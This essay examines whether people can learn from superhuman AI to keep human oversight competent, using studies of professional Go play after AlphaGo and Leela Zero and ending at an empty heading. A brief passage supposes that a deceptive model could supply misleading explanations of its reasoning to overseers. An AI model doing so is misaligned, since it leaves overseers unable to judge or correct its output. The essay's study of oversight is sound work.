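# Humans learning from superhuman AI, and whether it can keep human oversight competent

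## What an overseer has to know, and why superhuman AI creates a gap

Human oversight of AI means that people check whether an AI system's output is good enough to act on, and stop or correct the system when it is not. This assumes that they can tell good output from bad. That assumption is in doubt for superhuman AI, which outperforms the best humans at a given task, though not necessarily in every instance of it. One proposed remedy is to teach these overseers some of what the AI knows. Most of the evidence on whether this can work comes from Go and chess, where programs surpassed the best humans years ago and people have studied the programs' play ever since.

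On March 10, 2016, in Seoul, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played its second game of the board game Go against Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world championships. On move 37 AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Conventional theory considered that too high, because it lets the opponent take solid territory underneath. DeepMind's chief executive recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. Michael Redmond, who was commentating in English and holds the highest professional rank, 9 dan, told the American Go E-Journal the next day that it had come as a real surprise. About a hundred moves later, by Hassabis's account, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. DeepMind has an interest in that story, but a later analysis by the Go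 program KataGo supports the move. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have made one exchange first and then played the same move.

Experts also struggled to judge who was winning. Redmond thought Lee had a pretty good chance until the middle game. According to American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016), Hassabis said afterwards that AlphaGo's own estimate had favoured a win from the midway point, while the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead. Scientific American's *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* reports that Redmond also called the first game "very close" towards its end, while Hassabis shook his head, and that Lee then resigned.

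Deferring to the machine would not have been safe either. Lee won the fourth game with move 78, which commentators called brilliant. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that Redmond went over the game and became convinced the move did not work. AlphaGo had answered it with a fatal mistake. Experts can also overestimate a program. In 1997 the chess program Deep Blue was losing its first game against the world champion Garry Kasparov. Its engineer Murray Campbell said on UALR Public Radio (2014) that it was calculating a move that would hold out as long as possible, then switched to a different one at the last second. Kasparov reportedly attributed the odd move to superior intelligence, but it was probably caused by a bug.

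### Go, chess and the programs that play them

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives compensation points called komi. In the Seoul match the komi was 7.5 points, according to Wikipedia, and the half point rules out a tie. A weaker player may start with extra stones on the board, and the number of these handicap stones indicates the gap in strength. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* records that earlier programs had beaten 9-dan professionals with handicaps of four or five stones.

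Chess players measure differences in skill with Elo ratings, and Go researchers often do too. Only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. A player rated *d* higher than an opponent should score, on average, 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the available points, or about 76% for a difference of 200 and 91% for a difference of 400.

An engine is a program that plays and evaluates a game such as Go. It cannot examine every possible position. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) estimates that a game of Go has around 150 moves with around 250 choices at each, which gives a tree of roughly 10^360 positions. AlphaGo handled this by combining two neural networks with a search.

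The policy network gives each possible move a probability. DeepMind first trained it to predict some 30 million moves by strong human players, then improved it by having it play against earlier versions of itself. Without search, the imitating version won 11% of its games against an older program called Pachi, and the improved version won 85%. The value network estimates the chance of winning from a given position. DeepMind trained it on the results of 30 million games of self-play. The win rate that engines now show their users, from 0 to 100%, developed from this estimate.

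The search starts from the current board and follows promising or little-explored lines a limited number of moves ahead. The policy guides which moves to try, and the value network scores the positions they lead to. A faster, cruder policy also plays some of those positions out to the end, which gives a second estimate of who will win. These results help determine which lines the search explores next. AlphaGo then plays the move that its search has visited most.

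Move 37 shows how the parts of what an overseer has to know can conflict. The policy network trained to imitate human play put the chance of a human playing the move at about 1 in 10,000. DeepMind's programmers told Redmond that it was at the very edge of the search until the analysis of variations moved it to the top. Human habit gave no reason to play it, and the number that favored it came without an explanation. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes how much such a number can reflect. Nobody can exactly measure "influence", the effect of stones on the area around them, but the value network takes every stone on the board into account at once. In one game AlphaGo laid six stones along the second line for only four points of territory, which a Go proverb equates with defeat, and went on to secure a winning advantage. A reviewer who applied textbook principles would have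 rejected the whole sequence.

AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero dropped the human games and learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi purely from self-play.

### When judging is easier than producing

An overseer does not need to be able to do the work. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI, requires only that reviewers can verify an output, on the grounds that verifying is generally easier than producing. Its example is a developer who could not write an optimal sorting algorithm but can check that one works. This somewhat understates the reviewer's task, because establishing that a program sorts every possible list is much harder than seeing that it sorted one.

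*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) borrows from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computation they need, the distinction between answering a question and checking an answer. The class P contains questions that a computer can answer quickly, and NP contains questions for which it can quickly check a supplied answer. If H is a judge with limited time, H(*q*) is enough for a question *q* that the judge can settle alone. If the judge can only recognise a good answer, the AI has to find an *x* that the judge accepts, written ∃*x* H(*q*, *x*). For example, a person who could never steer a simulated robot through a backflip can still see whether it did one.

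Irving and colleagues write that nobody can judge a Go move by AlphaZero without being roughly as strong as AlphaZero. They suggest having a second copy of the program reply to the move and the two copies play on until the game is over and a novice can count the score. This tests whether some move holds up against every reply, or ∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*), where H is the human's judgment, with more alternations as the game goes on. Their proposal that AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge follows this model. It works in Go because both players are strong and the rules settle who won, though counting the score doesn't make the novice any better at judging the next move. Elsewhere, it depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which they treat as an empirical matter.

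Most work has no final score to check it against. In *Ascertaining Learning*, which is about university mathematics, Osano (2026) separates bounded checks from unbounded ones. Suppose an AI claims that (1, 1) is an eigenvector of the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), meaning that the matrix only stretches it. Multiplying the two gives (3, 3), three times the original, so the claim is true. This check is bounded, and a student who didn't know how to find eigenvectors could do it. Now suppose the AI has modelled a population with an exponential curve when a logistic one, which levels off, might be right. There is nothing to substitute back, so this check is unbounded. Osano argues that it takes about as much competence as building the model, and sometimes more, because a convincing mistake can be harder to spot than to avoid. Osano doesn't measure this, but the commentary in Seoul fits the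 argument well.

Much of what people now ask AI to do is unbounded. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that there is often no single correct answer to check long texts or computer code against. AI agents also carry out many steps without direct human involvement, so they make decisions that the overseer may never see.

### The oversight capability gap

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, in which people monitor the system and intervene when needed. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. In the paper's framework, whether overseers catch errors depends on how detectable the errors are and how well the overseers can detect them, and catching errors helps only if the available interventions work.

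The oversight capability gap is the difference between the competence needed to judge an AI's output and the competence its overseers have. It depends on the task and the overseers as much as on the AI. For example, a mediocre medical chatbot can create a wide gap for a patient, while a superhuman sudoku solver creates none because anyone can check a completed grid.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, use a broader notion, which they developed for companies that hand AI research over to AI. They define oversight as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. *Oversight demand* is how much oversight the process needs, and *oversight capacity* is the ability to supply it, including expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. The *oversight gap* is the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved, and they propose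 metrics for tracking it. An organisation with enough capacity may still have a gap, for example if it has able reviewers but skips the review to save money.

One gap can exist without the other. A laboratory whose reviewers understand every line of code but have time to read only a tenth of it has an oversight gap but no capability gap, and teaching them more would do little good. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a similar problem, the "Measurability Gap", in which AI's execution grows faster than anyone's ability to verify it reliably. Better monitoring software could narrow the gap that Chan and colleagues describe without any reviewer learning anything. The capability gap is the part of the problem that teaching could address.

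The gap can also widen while the AI stays the same. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants where automation had taken over the routine work, leaving operators to monitor a process they no longer practised controlling and to step in when the automation failed. Bainbridge argued that the knowledge this requires develops only through use, and that operators at the time were relying on skills from their years of manual control, which later generations could not be expected to have. Bainbridge also saw a second difficulty, which would remain even if operators kept their skills. If a plant uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough, a human has no clear basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept, and Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

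### Teaching the overseer

The proposal to teach overseers aims to make their task possible again. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) make this proposal for large language models in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. The model would act as a tutor, tracking what the person already understands and choosing material slightly beyond that. In one of their hypothetical examples, a chess model leads a player through puzzles built around a concept no human has a name for. They value the resulting understanding for its own sake, as a way for people to keep up with the systems.

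Learning from a superhuman AI can improve human oversight only if the AI contains knowledge that people lack and somebody extracts it in a form that a person can study. That person then has to learn it, retain it, and use it to judge the AI's output better.

Any of these steps can fail. A move may be strong only because the search examined thousands of positions, in which case there is nothing general to teach. An explanation drawn from a model may be a plausible story that has little to do with how the model works, and a deceptive model could supply one on purpose. Kim and colleagues concede that their method relies on the model's cooperation, and they recommend inspecting a model's internals directly when the stakes are high. A student may memorise a move without grasping when it applies, or grasp it and lose it for lack of practice. Even lasting skill may not help an overseer catch the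 AI's errors, because someone who learned from an engine may have picked up its mistakes too.

Teaching changes what an overseer can judge unaided, whereas assistance helps only while the AI is present. The distinction goes back at least to *Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991), which separated effects *with* a technology, seen while a person works with it, from effects *of* it, which remain when the person works alone. A commentator with a modern engine's win rate on the screen would have known who was ahead in Seoul, but only an unaided check, a test with no AI available, can show whether the same commentator would know with the screen off. Assistance is enough for many jobs, but it has a weakness as a safeguard, because an overseer who reads off a second AI's verdict is only as reliable as that AI.

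In machine verification, software does the checking instead of a human. For example, a test suite runs the code, or a proof checker confirms each step of a formal proof. *HAIF* recommends such tools over "performative human review" where AI is more capable than every available reviewer, and this seems sound for bounded checks. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) objects to letting AI systems verify themselves, because they cannot detect errors they make consistently, and because even a perfect check would establish correctness without accountability, which requires a person who understands the content and accepts responsibility for its use. The second objection explains why a hospital or a court might insist on a competent human, but it gives no reason to expect that person to catch errors.

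Go professionals began learning from AlphaGo before they had a method for doing so. When it played the Chinese champion Ke Jie in 2017, the professional Stephanie Yin called it "a teacher for all of us" in a report carried by the American Go E-Journal. But AlphaGo did not explain its moves. Redmond said that players had been making their own translations and interpretations of one corner invasion, which had been unheard of before AlphaGo played it.

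## How professional Go decisions changed after AlphaGo

Go databases record tens of thousands of professional games move by move, including some played decades before AlphaGo. Researchers can use a modern engine to grade every move by the same standard and see whether play improved once professionals could learn from a superhuman AI. Because professional tournaments ban engines during play, the games test how well players find good moves unaided, but not whether they can catch an engine's bad moves.

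### How an engine grades a human move

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, graded more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. Their judge was KataGo. For each move, KataGo took the position the player had faced, chose a move of its own, and estimated the player's win rate after each of the two moves. This took about 10,000 simulated positions per decision, or 58 billion in all. The Decision Quality Index (DQI) is 100% minus the win rate that the human move gave up:

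DQI = 100% − (win rate after the engine's move − win rate after the human's move)

If KataGo's move would give a player a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the player has given up 3 percentage points, so the DQI is 97. Playing KataGo's move scores 100.

The researchers graded only the first 60 moves of each game, 30 by each player, because their earlier work suggested that players had learned mostly in that part of the game. They therefore did not grade most of the moves in a typical game.

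### Sixty-six flat years

Shin and colleagues found that decision quality stayed roughly flat from 1950 to 2016, although they had expected some gradual progress. It then rose markedly after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of superhuman engines in 2017.

One possible exception was the quality of the first ten moves, which seems to have improved slightly in the 1980s and then declined. Shin and colleagues suggest that players may have discovered better openings at the time but dropped them because they couldn't see how good they were.

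The flat line doesn't show that the professionals of 1950 were as good as those of 2015. The statistical model gives each player a separate baseline and estimates how far players were above or below their own baselines in a given year. If each generation started out stronger than the last but players improved little during their careers, the baselines would be higher for each generation and the yearly line would still look flat. An influx of stronger newcomers can't explain the rise after 2016, however, because the model compares players with their own earlier play.

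### New moves nearly caught up

The paper's second measure is the Novelty Index. A game's novel move is the first move at which the sequence so far matches no earlier game in the database, and the index is 60 minus that move's number. If the first nine moves have been played before in that order and the tenth makes the sequence new, the index is 50. A higher index means the players departed from known sequences sooner.

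The index tends to fall over time because each recorded game leaves fewer openings untried, but it rose sharply after superhuman AI arrived.

To connect novelty with quality, Shin and colleagues fitted this regression to all 5.8 million moves:

DQI = β₁ · After + β₂ · Novel + β₃ · (After × Novel) + move-number effect + player effect + error

"After" is 1 for moves played after the advent of superhuman AI and 0 otherwise, and "Novel" is 1 for the novel move of a game. The move-number effect makes sure that the model compares moves from the same point in the game. The estimates were β₁ = +0.598, β₂ = −0.608 and β₃ = +0.515, all in percentage points of win rate. Adding them up gives the following averages, relative to an ordinary move before superhuman AI:

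| | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moves | 0 | +0.60 | 0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 | 1.11 |

Before AlphaGo, a player who played a novel move lost about 0.6 points more than one who played an ordinary move at the same stage of the game. After AlphaGo, the difference was about 0.1 points.

The paper's title suggests that novelty drove the improvement, but the regression only weakly supports that. By this definition, a game has only one novel move, and every later move counts as ordinary even though the position may be new to the players. Over 60 moves, the 59 ordinary ones gained about 35 points and the novel one gained 1.1, which is 3% of the total. A good new move could also make the following moves easier to play well, and the regression would not pick that up. But Shin and colleagues list whether AI increased novelty and thereby quality as an open question.

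A gain of 0.6 percentage points per move is tiny, but it could add up because each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves. If one of two evenly matched players improved by that much and the other didn't, the first player's win rate would rise by about 18 percentage points by move 60, from 50% to roughly 68%. If both improved equally, neither would gain an advantage. The 68% is also an engine's estimate based on games between engines, and a human could easily lose the advantage during the rest of the game.

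### Watching AlphaGo and consulting an open engine

AlphaGo was never available to players, who could see its published games but could not use it to analyze a position. Public engines later let them do this, particularly Leela Zero, an open-source program based on the methods of AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero. In *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2021) used the delay between AlphaGo and Leela Zero to investigate what professionals had learned from.

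The study used Leela Zero to evaluate 1.3 million moves from entire games between South Korean professionals, played from January 2014 to March 2020. The Human-AI Gap measures how much a move lowers the player's win rate, or 100 minus the DQI. The average gap was 3.52 points but the median was only 1.68, so a minority of moves with large gaps accounts for much of the average.

Shin, Kim and Kim split the games at two dates: March 15, 2016, when AlphaGo finished its match against Lee Sedol, and October 25, 2017, when Leela Zero came out. In the 19 months between those dates, the gap barely narrowed. It narrowed much more after Leela Zero's release, but only in each player's first 50 moves. From a player's 51st move to the 140th, the curves from before and after AI overlap. Players apparently failed to improve in the middle game, although they had plenty of room to do so. Shin, Kim and Kim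 suggest this is because middle-game positions are too complex and vary too much from one game to the next.

In their interpretation, AlphaGo's games revealed only its actions, while Leela Zero revealed its "reasoning processes". That phrase overstates what Leela Zero shows, which is its candidate moves, a win rate for each, and the likely continuation, without any reasons. A player can see that one move is four points better than another and follow the likely sequel, but has to work out the principle alone.

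Open engines also let professionals test their own decisions, which AlphaGo's published games did not. A professional with Leela Zero at home could get an evaluation of every move in last night's game, then try alternatives and get those evaluated too. Players may have improved because of this volume of feedback on their own decisions, and not because of any insight into how the engine chooses moves. They may also have simply needed a year and a half to absorb AlphaGo's games. The data can't separate these explanations, but they suggest that even experts who closely study a superhuman system's output learn much less from it than from being able to query the system about their own cases.

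Shin, Kim and Kim also used professionals in military service as a comparison group. South Korean men have to serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29. During that time, Go professionals can play in at most one tournament a month, and they have neither the time nor the computers to study with an engine. After Leela Zero's release, the gap began to shrink significantly among players with access to AI, but it stayed roughly level among those in the military, with a significant change in only one month.

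The comparison with players in military service is clever but limited. Soldiers also miss ordinary practice and discussion with other professionals, so lack of access to engines isn't the only difference. They play few games, which makes a real improvement harder to detect. And because military service kept players from both studying AlphaGo's games and using Leela Zero, it is hard to tell from the comparison which mattered more.

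### Fewer and smaller mistakes

In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, a separate team, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), studied a wider group of players but only the first 30 moves of each game. They also used Leela Zero, grading 749,190 moves from 24,973 major games that 1,241 professionals played from 2015 to 2019. They dated public access to superhuman Go AI from February 2017, when an update to the older program Leela made it the first publicly available engine stronger than the best humans.

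Before the update, professionals lost an average of 2.47 points per move in the opening compared with the engine. Afterwards they lost 0.756 points less, a reduction of nearly a third. The change was gradual, as it would be if players were learning a skill. When Choi and colleagues allowed for a trend, the estimated improvement was only about 0.2 points in the first full quarter after the update, and it grew by about 0.12 points each quarter after that.

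Choi and colleagues defined an error as a move that lowers the player's win rate by at least 10 percentage points. Such errors are rare in professional openings, and their number fell by 33.7%. The estimates imply that a player went from making about one every six games to one every nine. The worst mistake of the opening shrank by 21.9%, from roughly 6.5 points to 5. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player in 2020, said professionals used to replay a game together and argue about which move had been the error. Those discussions became "almost meaningless", he said, once an engine could show the drop in win rate.

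The effect was largest early in the game. Choi and colleagues measured it by how much more younger players improved than older ones. The difference was 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves, but only 0.050 on average over the first 180. Each player makes half of those moves, so the totals are about 3 points and 4.5 points, and roughly two thirds of the younger players' extra gain came in the first 30 moves. Choi and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty, because a nearly empty board has too many possibilities to calculate and players used to rely on convention, which an engine can correct. Another explanation is that openings resemble each other, so players can memorise what the engine does in them.

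Better openings helped players win slightly more often. In these data, a player who gave up one point less per move over 15 opening moves won about 2.6 percentage points more often, while an engine would value the same improvement at 15 points. At that rough ratio, the 18-point advantage in the earlier example would add about three percentage points to a player's chance of winning a game between humans. Most of the advantage presumably disappears in the middle game, where human moves are furthest from the engine's and where South Korean professionals had not improved.

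### Who gained most

Choi and colleagues split players at the median age, about 27. The younger half improved by 0.20 to 0.27 more points per move than the older half, depending on the controls. Compared with the oldest of three age groups, the youngest improved by 0.34 points more and the middle group by 0.25 points more. They attribute this to younger people being more open to new technology and better at using it, but they had no data on how much any individual used an engine. Younger players may have learned more from each hour of study or just studied for more hours.

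There was a similar difference between countries. Move quality in China, South Korea and Japan had been similar before 2017, but in a 2023 version of their paper, Choi, Kang and colleagues estimated that players from China and South Korea then improved by 0.23 to 0.32 points more than players from Japan. AlphaGo had played its famous matches in China and South Korea and none in Japan, where people also searched for it online far less. An expert told the researchers that Japanese players tend to regard Go as an art form and were reluctant to let engines into it.

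Professionals at every skill level improved, and the weaker ones improved somewhat more, which slightly narrowed the differences among them. The bottom two tenths reduced their losses by up to 49.3%, compared with up to 44.8% for the top tenth. This is more encouraging than an earlier result from chess, where computers of the 1970s to 1990s helped only players weaker than the machines; by 2017, every Go professional was weaker than the machine.

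The differences by age and country may matter more for human oversight than the difference by skill. Everyone in the sample played Go for a living, and the engines were free and came out everywhere at about the same time. But the older half of the profession, which would include many of its most senior judges, learned noticeably less.

### Was it the AI?

Shin and colleagues compare professional Go in the years before and after AlphaGo. Because nobody can observe how the game would have developed without AlphaGo, this comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time.

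Motivation is one possible explanation for the improvement, though the timing counts against it. Lee Sedol said after the match, "AlphaGo made me realize that I must study Go more." Professionals who studied harder, or who dropped old conventions after seeing them fail, might have improved without using an engine. The essayist Karlsson similarly suggests that a superhuman system can help people improve by proving that something is possible. But these effects should have started in March 2016, and most of the improvement came later, once players had their own engines, as Karlsson also points out.

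Professional play may also have been changing before AlphaGo. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) studied professional games from 1980 to 2026 using a measure called strategic tension. They treat groups of stones and contested areas as a network and use KataGo to estimate how strongly each part depends on the others. Tension is high when a single move can affect many parts of the board. It was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled at a higher level than before. The first rise coincided with a generation of Go programs much weaker than professionals.

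This is consistent with the flat trend in decision quality, because tension is a matter of style, and random moves produce more of it than professional play does. It also means that professional Go was already changing before AlphaGo, and that some of what changed after 2016 may have begun earlier.

Choi and colleagues tried to rule out another explanation, that players benefited from extra practice against a computer and not from the engine's superior play. They found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, an earlier program. This is a poor test, because Crazy Stone was so weak that professionals had little reason to practise against it. Its Elo rating was just under 2,000, while the best humans were at around 3,800. With a difference of 1,800, the weaker side should score about 3 points in 100,000 games. The result therefore can't show what practice against a nearly equal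 program would have done.

The comparisons between groups are better evidence, though each has a weakness. Younger players might have been improving faster anyway, but Choi and colleagues found no sign of this before 2017. Training in China and South Korea could have improved for unrelated reasons. Older players and Japanese players used engines too, so the estimated differences should be smaller than the engines' full effect.

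Players' moves also show the engines' influence more directly. After the update to Leela, agreement with Leela Zero's first choice rose by 3.1 percentage points more among younger players than among older ones, or about half a move per opening. The difference was smaller for agreement with any of its top three or top five choices. Choi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that players were learning the very best move. It could partly be a ceiling effect, since professionals were always more likely to play one of the engine's top five moves than its first choice.

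Engines probably caused much of the improvement. It began in earnest in 2017, was stronger among young players, was stronger in China and South Korea than in Japan, and was absent among conscripts. Players also shifted towards the moves an engine rates highest. It is hard to think of an explanation without AI that covers all of this. How much of the improvement engines caused is less certain, because no study recorded who used them and for how long.

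### The engine as yardstick

All three studies of move quality define a good move as one that an engine rates highly. Shin, Kim and Kim say that their "optimal" decision is the best the engine can find, not the true best. Usually this matters little, since the engines are far stronger than any human. But players who copy an engine's habits will score higher whether or not those habits are good. Two of the studies used Leela Zero to grade moves, and South Korea's national team had trained with it, so to some extent the engine was used to grade players who had learned from it.

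Shin and colleagues also found the rise with KataGo, a different program, so the improvement is unlikely to merely reflect Leela Zero's peculiarities. But the two engines could still share mistakes. If both misjudge a certain kind of position and professionals have learned to misjudge it in the same way, the resulting move gets a DQI of 100, as if it were perfect.

Game results provide evidence that doesn't depend on an engine's evaluation of moves. Younger professionals won 53.1% of their games against older ones in 2015–2016 and 58.5% in 2017–2019. With controls for the players and their rankings, the increase was 2.4 percentage points, and better opening moves accounted for only about a fifth of it. This supports the finding that younger professionals gained more. It can't show that professionals as a whole became stronger, because every win in these games was another professional's loss.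 Testing that would require games against an opponent of constant strength, such as a fixed version of an engine.

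## Whether Go players gained judgement or memorised patterns

Professionals who play better openings than they did in 2015 may have become better at judging positions, or they may have memorised better openings. The difference matters for oversight because someone who has only memorised answers can check an AI's answers only to those problems. Judgement carries over to new problems, where oversight is most needed because answers to known problems can be looked up.

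Memory and judgement are hard to separate in Go, where experts depend heavily on familiar shapes. David Wu, who created KataGo and has played at a strong amateur level, describes in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* playing mainly by "snap pattern recognition", with some calculation on top. A professional's judgement may also consist largely of patterns. The important question is whether those patterns still work in positions the player hasn't studied.

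Shin and colleagues ran five tests of whether players had merely memorised the engine's moves, and concluded that memorisation alone can't explain the improvement. In September 2025 a competitive Go player rejected their reasoning on the blog TuesdayBornWhale. The post, *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, argues that the same data suggest Go AI has had a minimal effect on human performance.

### How a new board can contain no new decision

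Go players usually take the corners and sides first. Much of that play follows joseki, which are standard sequences for a single corner that give both players a fair result. Strong players have memorised many of them. While the centre is still empty, play in one corner often has little effect on the others.

Shin and colleagues identify new moves by comparing whole sequences, a method that comes from chess, where the board is smaller and the entire position matters to the next decision. The blog's author shows why this works badly in Go with a practice game that had reached move 36. The game had matched none of the 80,000 games in an online database since move 7, yet both players had played only moves they had memorised for that part of the board.

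Players can easily produce a new game from memorised moves alone. Suppose they know only 20 joseki of eight moves each and play one in every corner. That takes 32 moves and allows 20⁴ = 160,000 different boards, and the order in which players visit the corners multiplies the possibilities further. Shin and colleagues' database holds roughly 100,000 games, so most such games would count as new by move 32.

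Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, studied the first eight alternating moves in a corner across professional games from 2003 to 2021. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared shares of all patterns. It rose from about 0.005 to 0.05 after engines became available, which is equivalent to going from 200 equally popular patterns to 20. The four most common patterns' share of play rose from 8–13% to as much as 37%. One pattern that professionals had almost never played before 2017 soon accounted for 18.7%.

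Players also spent less time on these patterns and more on the later stages of the game, which suggests they were recalling moves prepared at home. But people who understand a position should also tend to agree about it, so convergence alone doesn't prove rote learning. Choi and colleagues found that the top tenth of players converged most, and attribute this to a better grasp of why the engine's moves work. The finding could also mean the best players prepare most thoroughly.

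Even a player who knows every joseki has to choose the one that suits the rest of the board. The blog's author estimates that a typical tournament game requires five to ten real decisions before move 60. If those decisions alone produced the 18-point gain in win rate estimated earlier for the opening, each would have had to improve by 1.8 to 3.6 points. Before the engines, professionals lost only about 2.5 points per opening move, though they may have lost more on hard decisions. Better memorised sequences therefore probably account for a good part of the gain.

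### The five tests

Shin and colleagues removed every move that matched KataGo's top choice, about 40% of the total. This would remove any best move a player had reproduced from memory. Decision quality in the remaining 60% still rose after 2016. The 60% is a share of moves, and the paper doesn't report how much of the improvement came from them.

Removing exact matches rules out only the memorisation of one top move per position. The opening almost always offers more than ten moves that engines and humans rate about equally, according to the blog's author, and players know which moves the engine ranks highly besides its first choice. Suppose KataGo's top move gives a 55% chance of winning, another move 54.5%, and the traditional human move 50%. A professional who memorises the 54.5% move, perhaps because Leela Zero ranked it first, improves from a DQI of 95 to 99.5 without ever matching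 KataGo. An engine's top move may also change from one search to the next. An Australian 3-dan amateur called xela points out in a forum thread started by petri, *how has NN go engines changed way the top people play*, that engines have some randomness in their search and often find several moves with similar evaluations.

By move 21, 99% of opening sequences are new as a whole, so Shin and colleagues reasoned that nobody could have memorised the best reply. They found improvement in moves 21 to 50 as well as in the first 20, but did not report any for moves 51 to 60. The local-pattern objection is strongest against this test, which assumes that a new board presents a new problem. At move 30, a player may be in the middle of a joseki (a standard local sequence) learned years ago.

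If players had memorised sequences of best moves, they should struggle once an opponent departs from the sequence. Shin and colleagues looked at the move played right after such a departure and again found that quality had risen. They illustrate the test with a game that opens on the four corner star points (dd, pp, dp and pd), where the third move is the departure and the fourth is the reply being tested. That reply takes the last empty corner, which requires very little judgement.

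Players match KataGo on only about 40% of moves, so the first departure from its choices probably usually comes early, when many moves are nearly equal and players know the usual answers to all of them. A test would be more revealing if it included only departures that lower the opponent's win rate by, say, five percentage points or more. Even then, a player may have memorised how to punish the most common mistakes.

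**New moves that differ from the engine's choice.** After 2016, players began leaving known sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues tested whether players were just copying the engine's discoveries by looking only at new moves that KataGo would not have chosen, and the trend remained. But a move that is new for the whole board can still belong to a familiar joseki, and it can be one of several nearly equal options.

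Shin and colleagues also generated 600,000 moves from engines playing each other and added them to the database, dated just before superhuman AI arrived. If players were copying new moves from engines, many of the players' moves should no longer have counted as new, but the trend hardly changed. However, at 60 moves per game, 600,000 moves make only 10,000 games, which would cover a small fraction of the 160,000 boards in the example above. A player could copy all four corners from an engine and still produce a sequence found in none of those games. Comparing corners separately would have been a fairer check.

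Together the tests make it very unlikely that professionals simply memorised whole engine games, but the blog's author says that nobody memorises Go that way. The tests provide little evidence about local memorisation. The critique is limited too, because it rests on one practice game and the experience of one competitive player. It shows that the improvement could be mostly memory but doesn't measure how much of it was. Its author also knows individual players who have clearly used AI to learn and improve.

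### Where in the game the improvement stops

If players improved by memorising corner sequences, the improvement should fade once fights in different parts of the board merge. The blog's author thinks this is what happened, and cites Shin, Kim and Kim as finding that professionals improved only up to move 60. The author argues that the first 60 moves are almost never decisive, and that players therefore failed to improve in the part of the game that matters most.

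But Shin, Kim and Kim number each player's moves separately, so the 50 moves in which they found improvement run to about move 100 of the game, and games averaged 216 moves. The limit of 60 comes from the later paper by Shin and colleagues. If the improvement extends to move 100, joseki can't easily explain all of it, because the critic says that local positions become more complex and connected after move 60.

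The later paper, however, reports improvement only up to move 50. The two studies cover different players and years, so the improvement could end anywhere from about move 50 to move 100. The case for memorisation is much stronger if the improvement ends near move 50.

Choi and colleagues' study of move quality, which compared players by age, also suggests that little changed later in the game. Its figures imply that between moves 31 and 180, younger players improved by only about 0.02 points per move more than older players. This comparison would miss anything that both age groups learned equally well.

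Robert Jasiek, another participant in petri's thread, objects that humans may show no improvement later in the game because they already play as well as the engine there. This is plausible for the endgame, which xela thinks top players have played almost perfectly for decades. It is a poor explanation for the middle game, where professionals still lost a lot compared with the engine's play. Players think AI has influenced their middle game. According to xela, engines are very good at responding to an attack by sacrificing the threatened stones or playing somewhere more important, and early fighting has become more common. But AI may have changed players' style without improving their moves.

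### What a percentage point is worth

All of these results measure mistakes in win rate, and the same loss of win rate can mean different things at different stages of the game. In the blog's example, run on a home computer, the engine gives White a 60% chance of winning from an empty board if komi is 7.5 points and 44% if it is 6.5. One point on the board is therefore worth about 16 percentage points of win rate in an even game. At that rate, the professionals' 18-percentage-point gain over the opening is worth roughly one point on the board.

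A point is worth much less once somebody is far ahead. Suppose the win rate follows the curve

W = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*/*c*))

where *s* is the player's expected lead in points and *c* reflects how uncertain the rest of the game is. The komi example gives a *c* of about 1.5. A one-point mistake then costs a player at 50% about 16 percentage points, but costs a player at 10% only 4.5. Since games tend to become more one-sided as they go on, win rates make early mistakes look larger than late ones.

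The blog's author accepts that this matters little when researchers compare moves from the same stage of the game, as Shin, Kim and Kim did for the years before and after AI. But it could still hide a real improvement if middle games have become closer. On the curve above, a half-point mistake by a player at 75% lowers their win rate by 6.5 percentage points, while a 0.4-point mistake by a player at 60% lowers it by 6.3. Players could therefore have made their middle-game mistakes a fifth smaller with almost no change in their average loss of win rate. Closer middle games are plausible because both sides now make fewer errors in the opening, but these studies don't test for them. The scaling problem weakens the critic's own evidence that players stopped improving after the opening.

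### Questioning the engine

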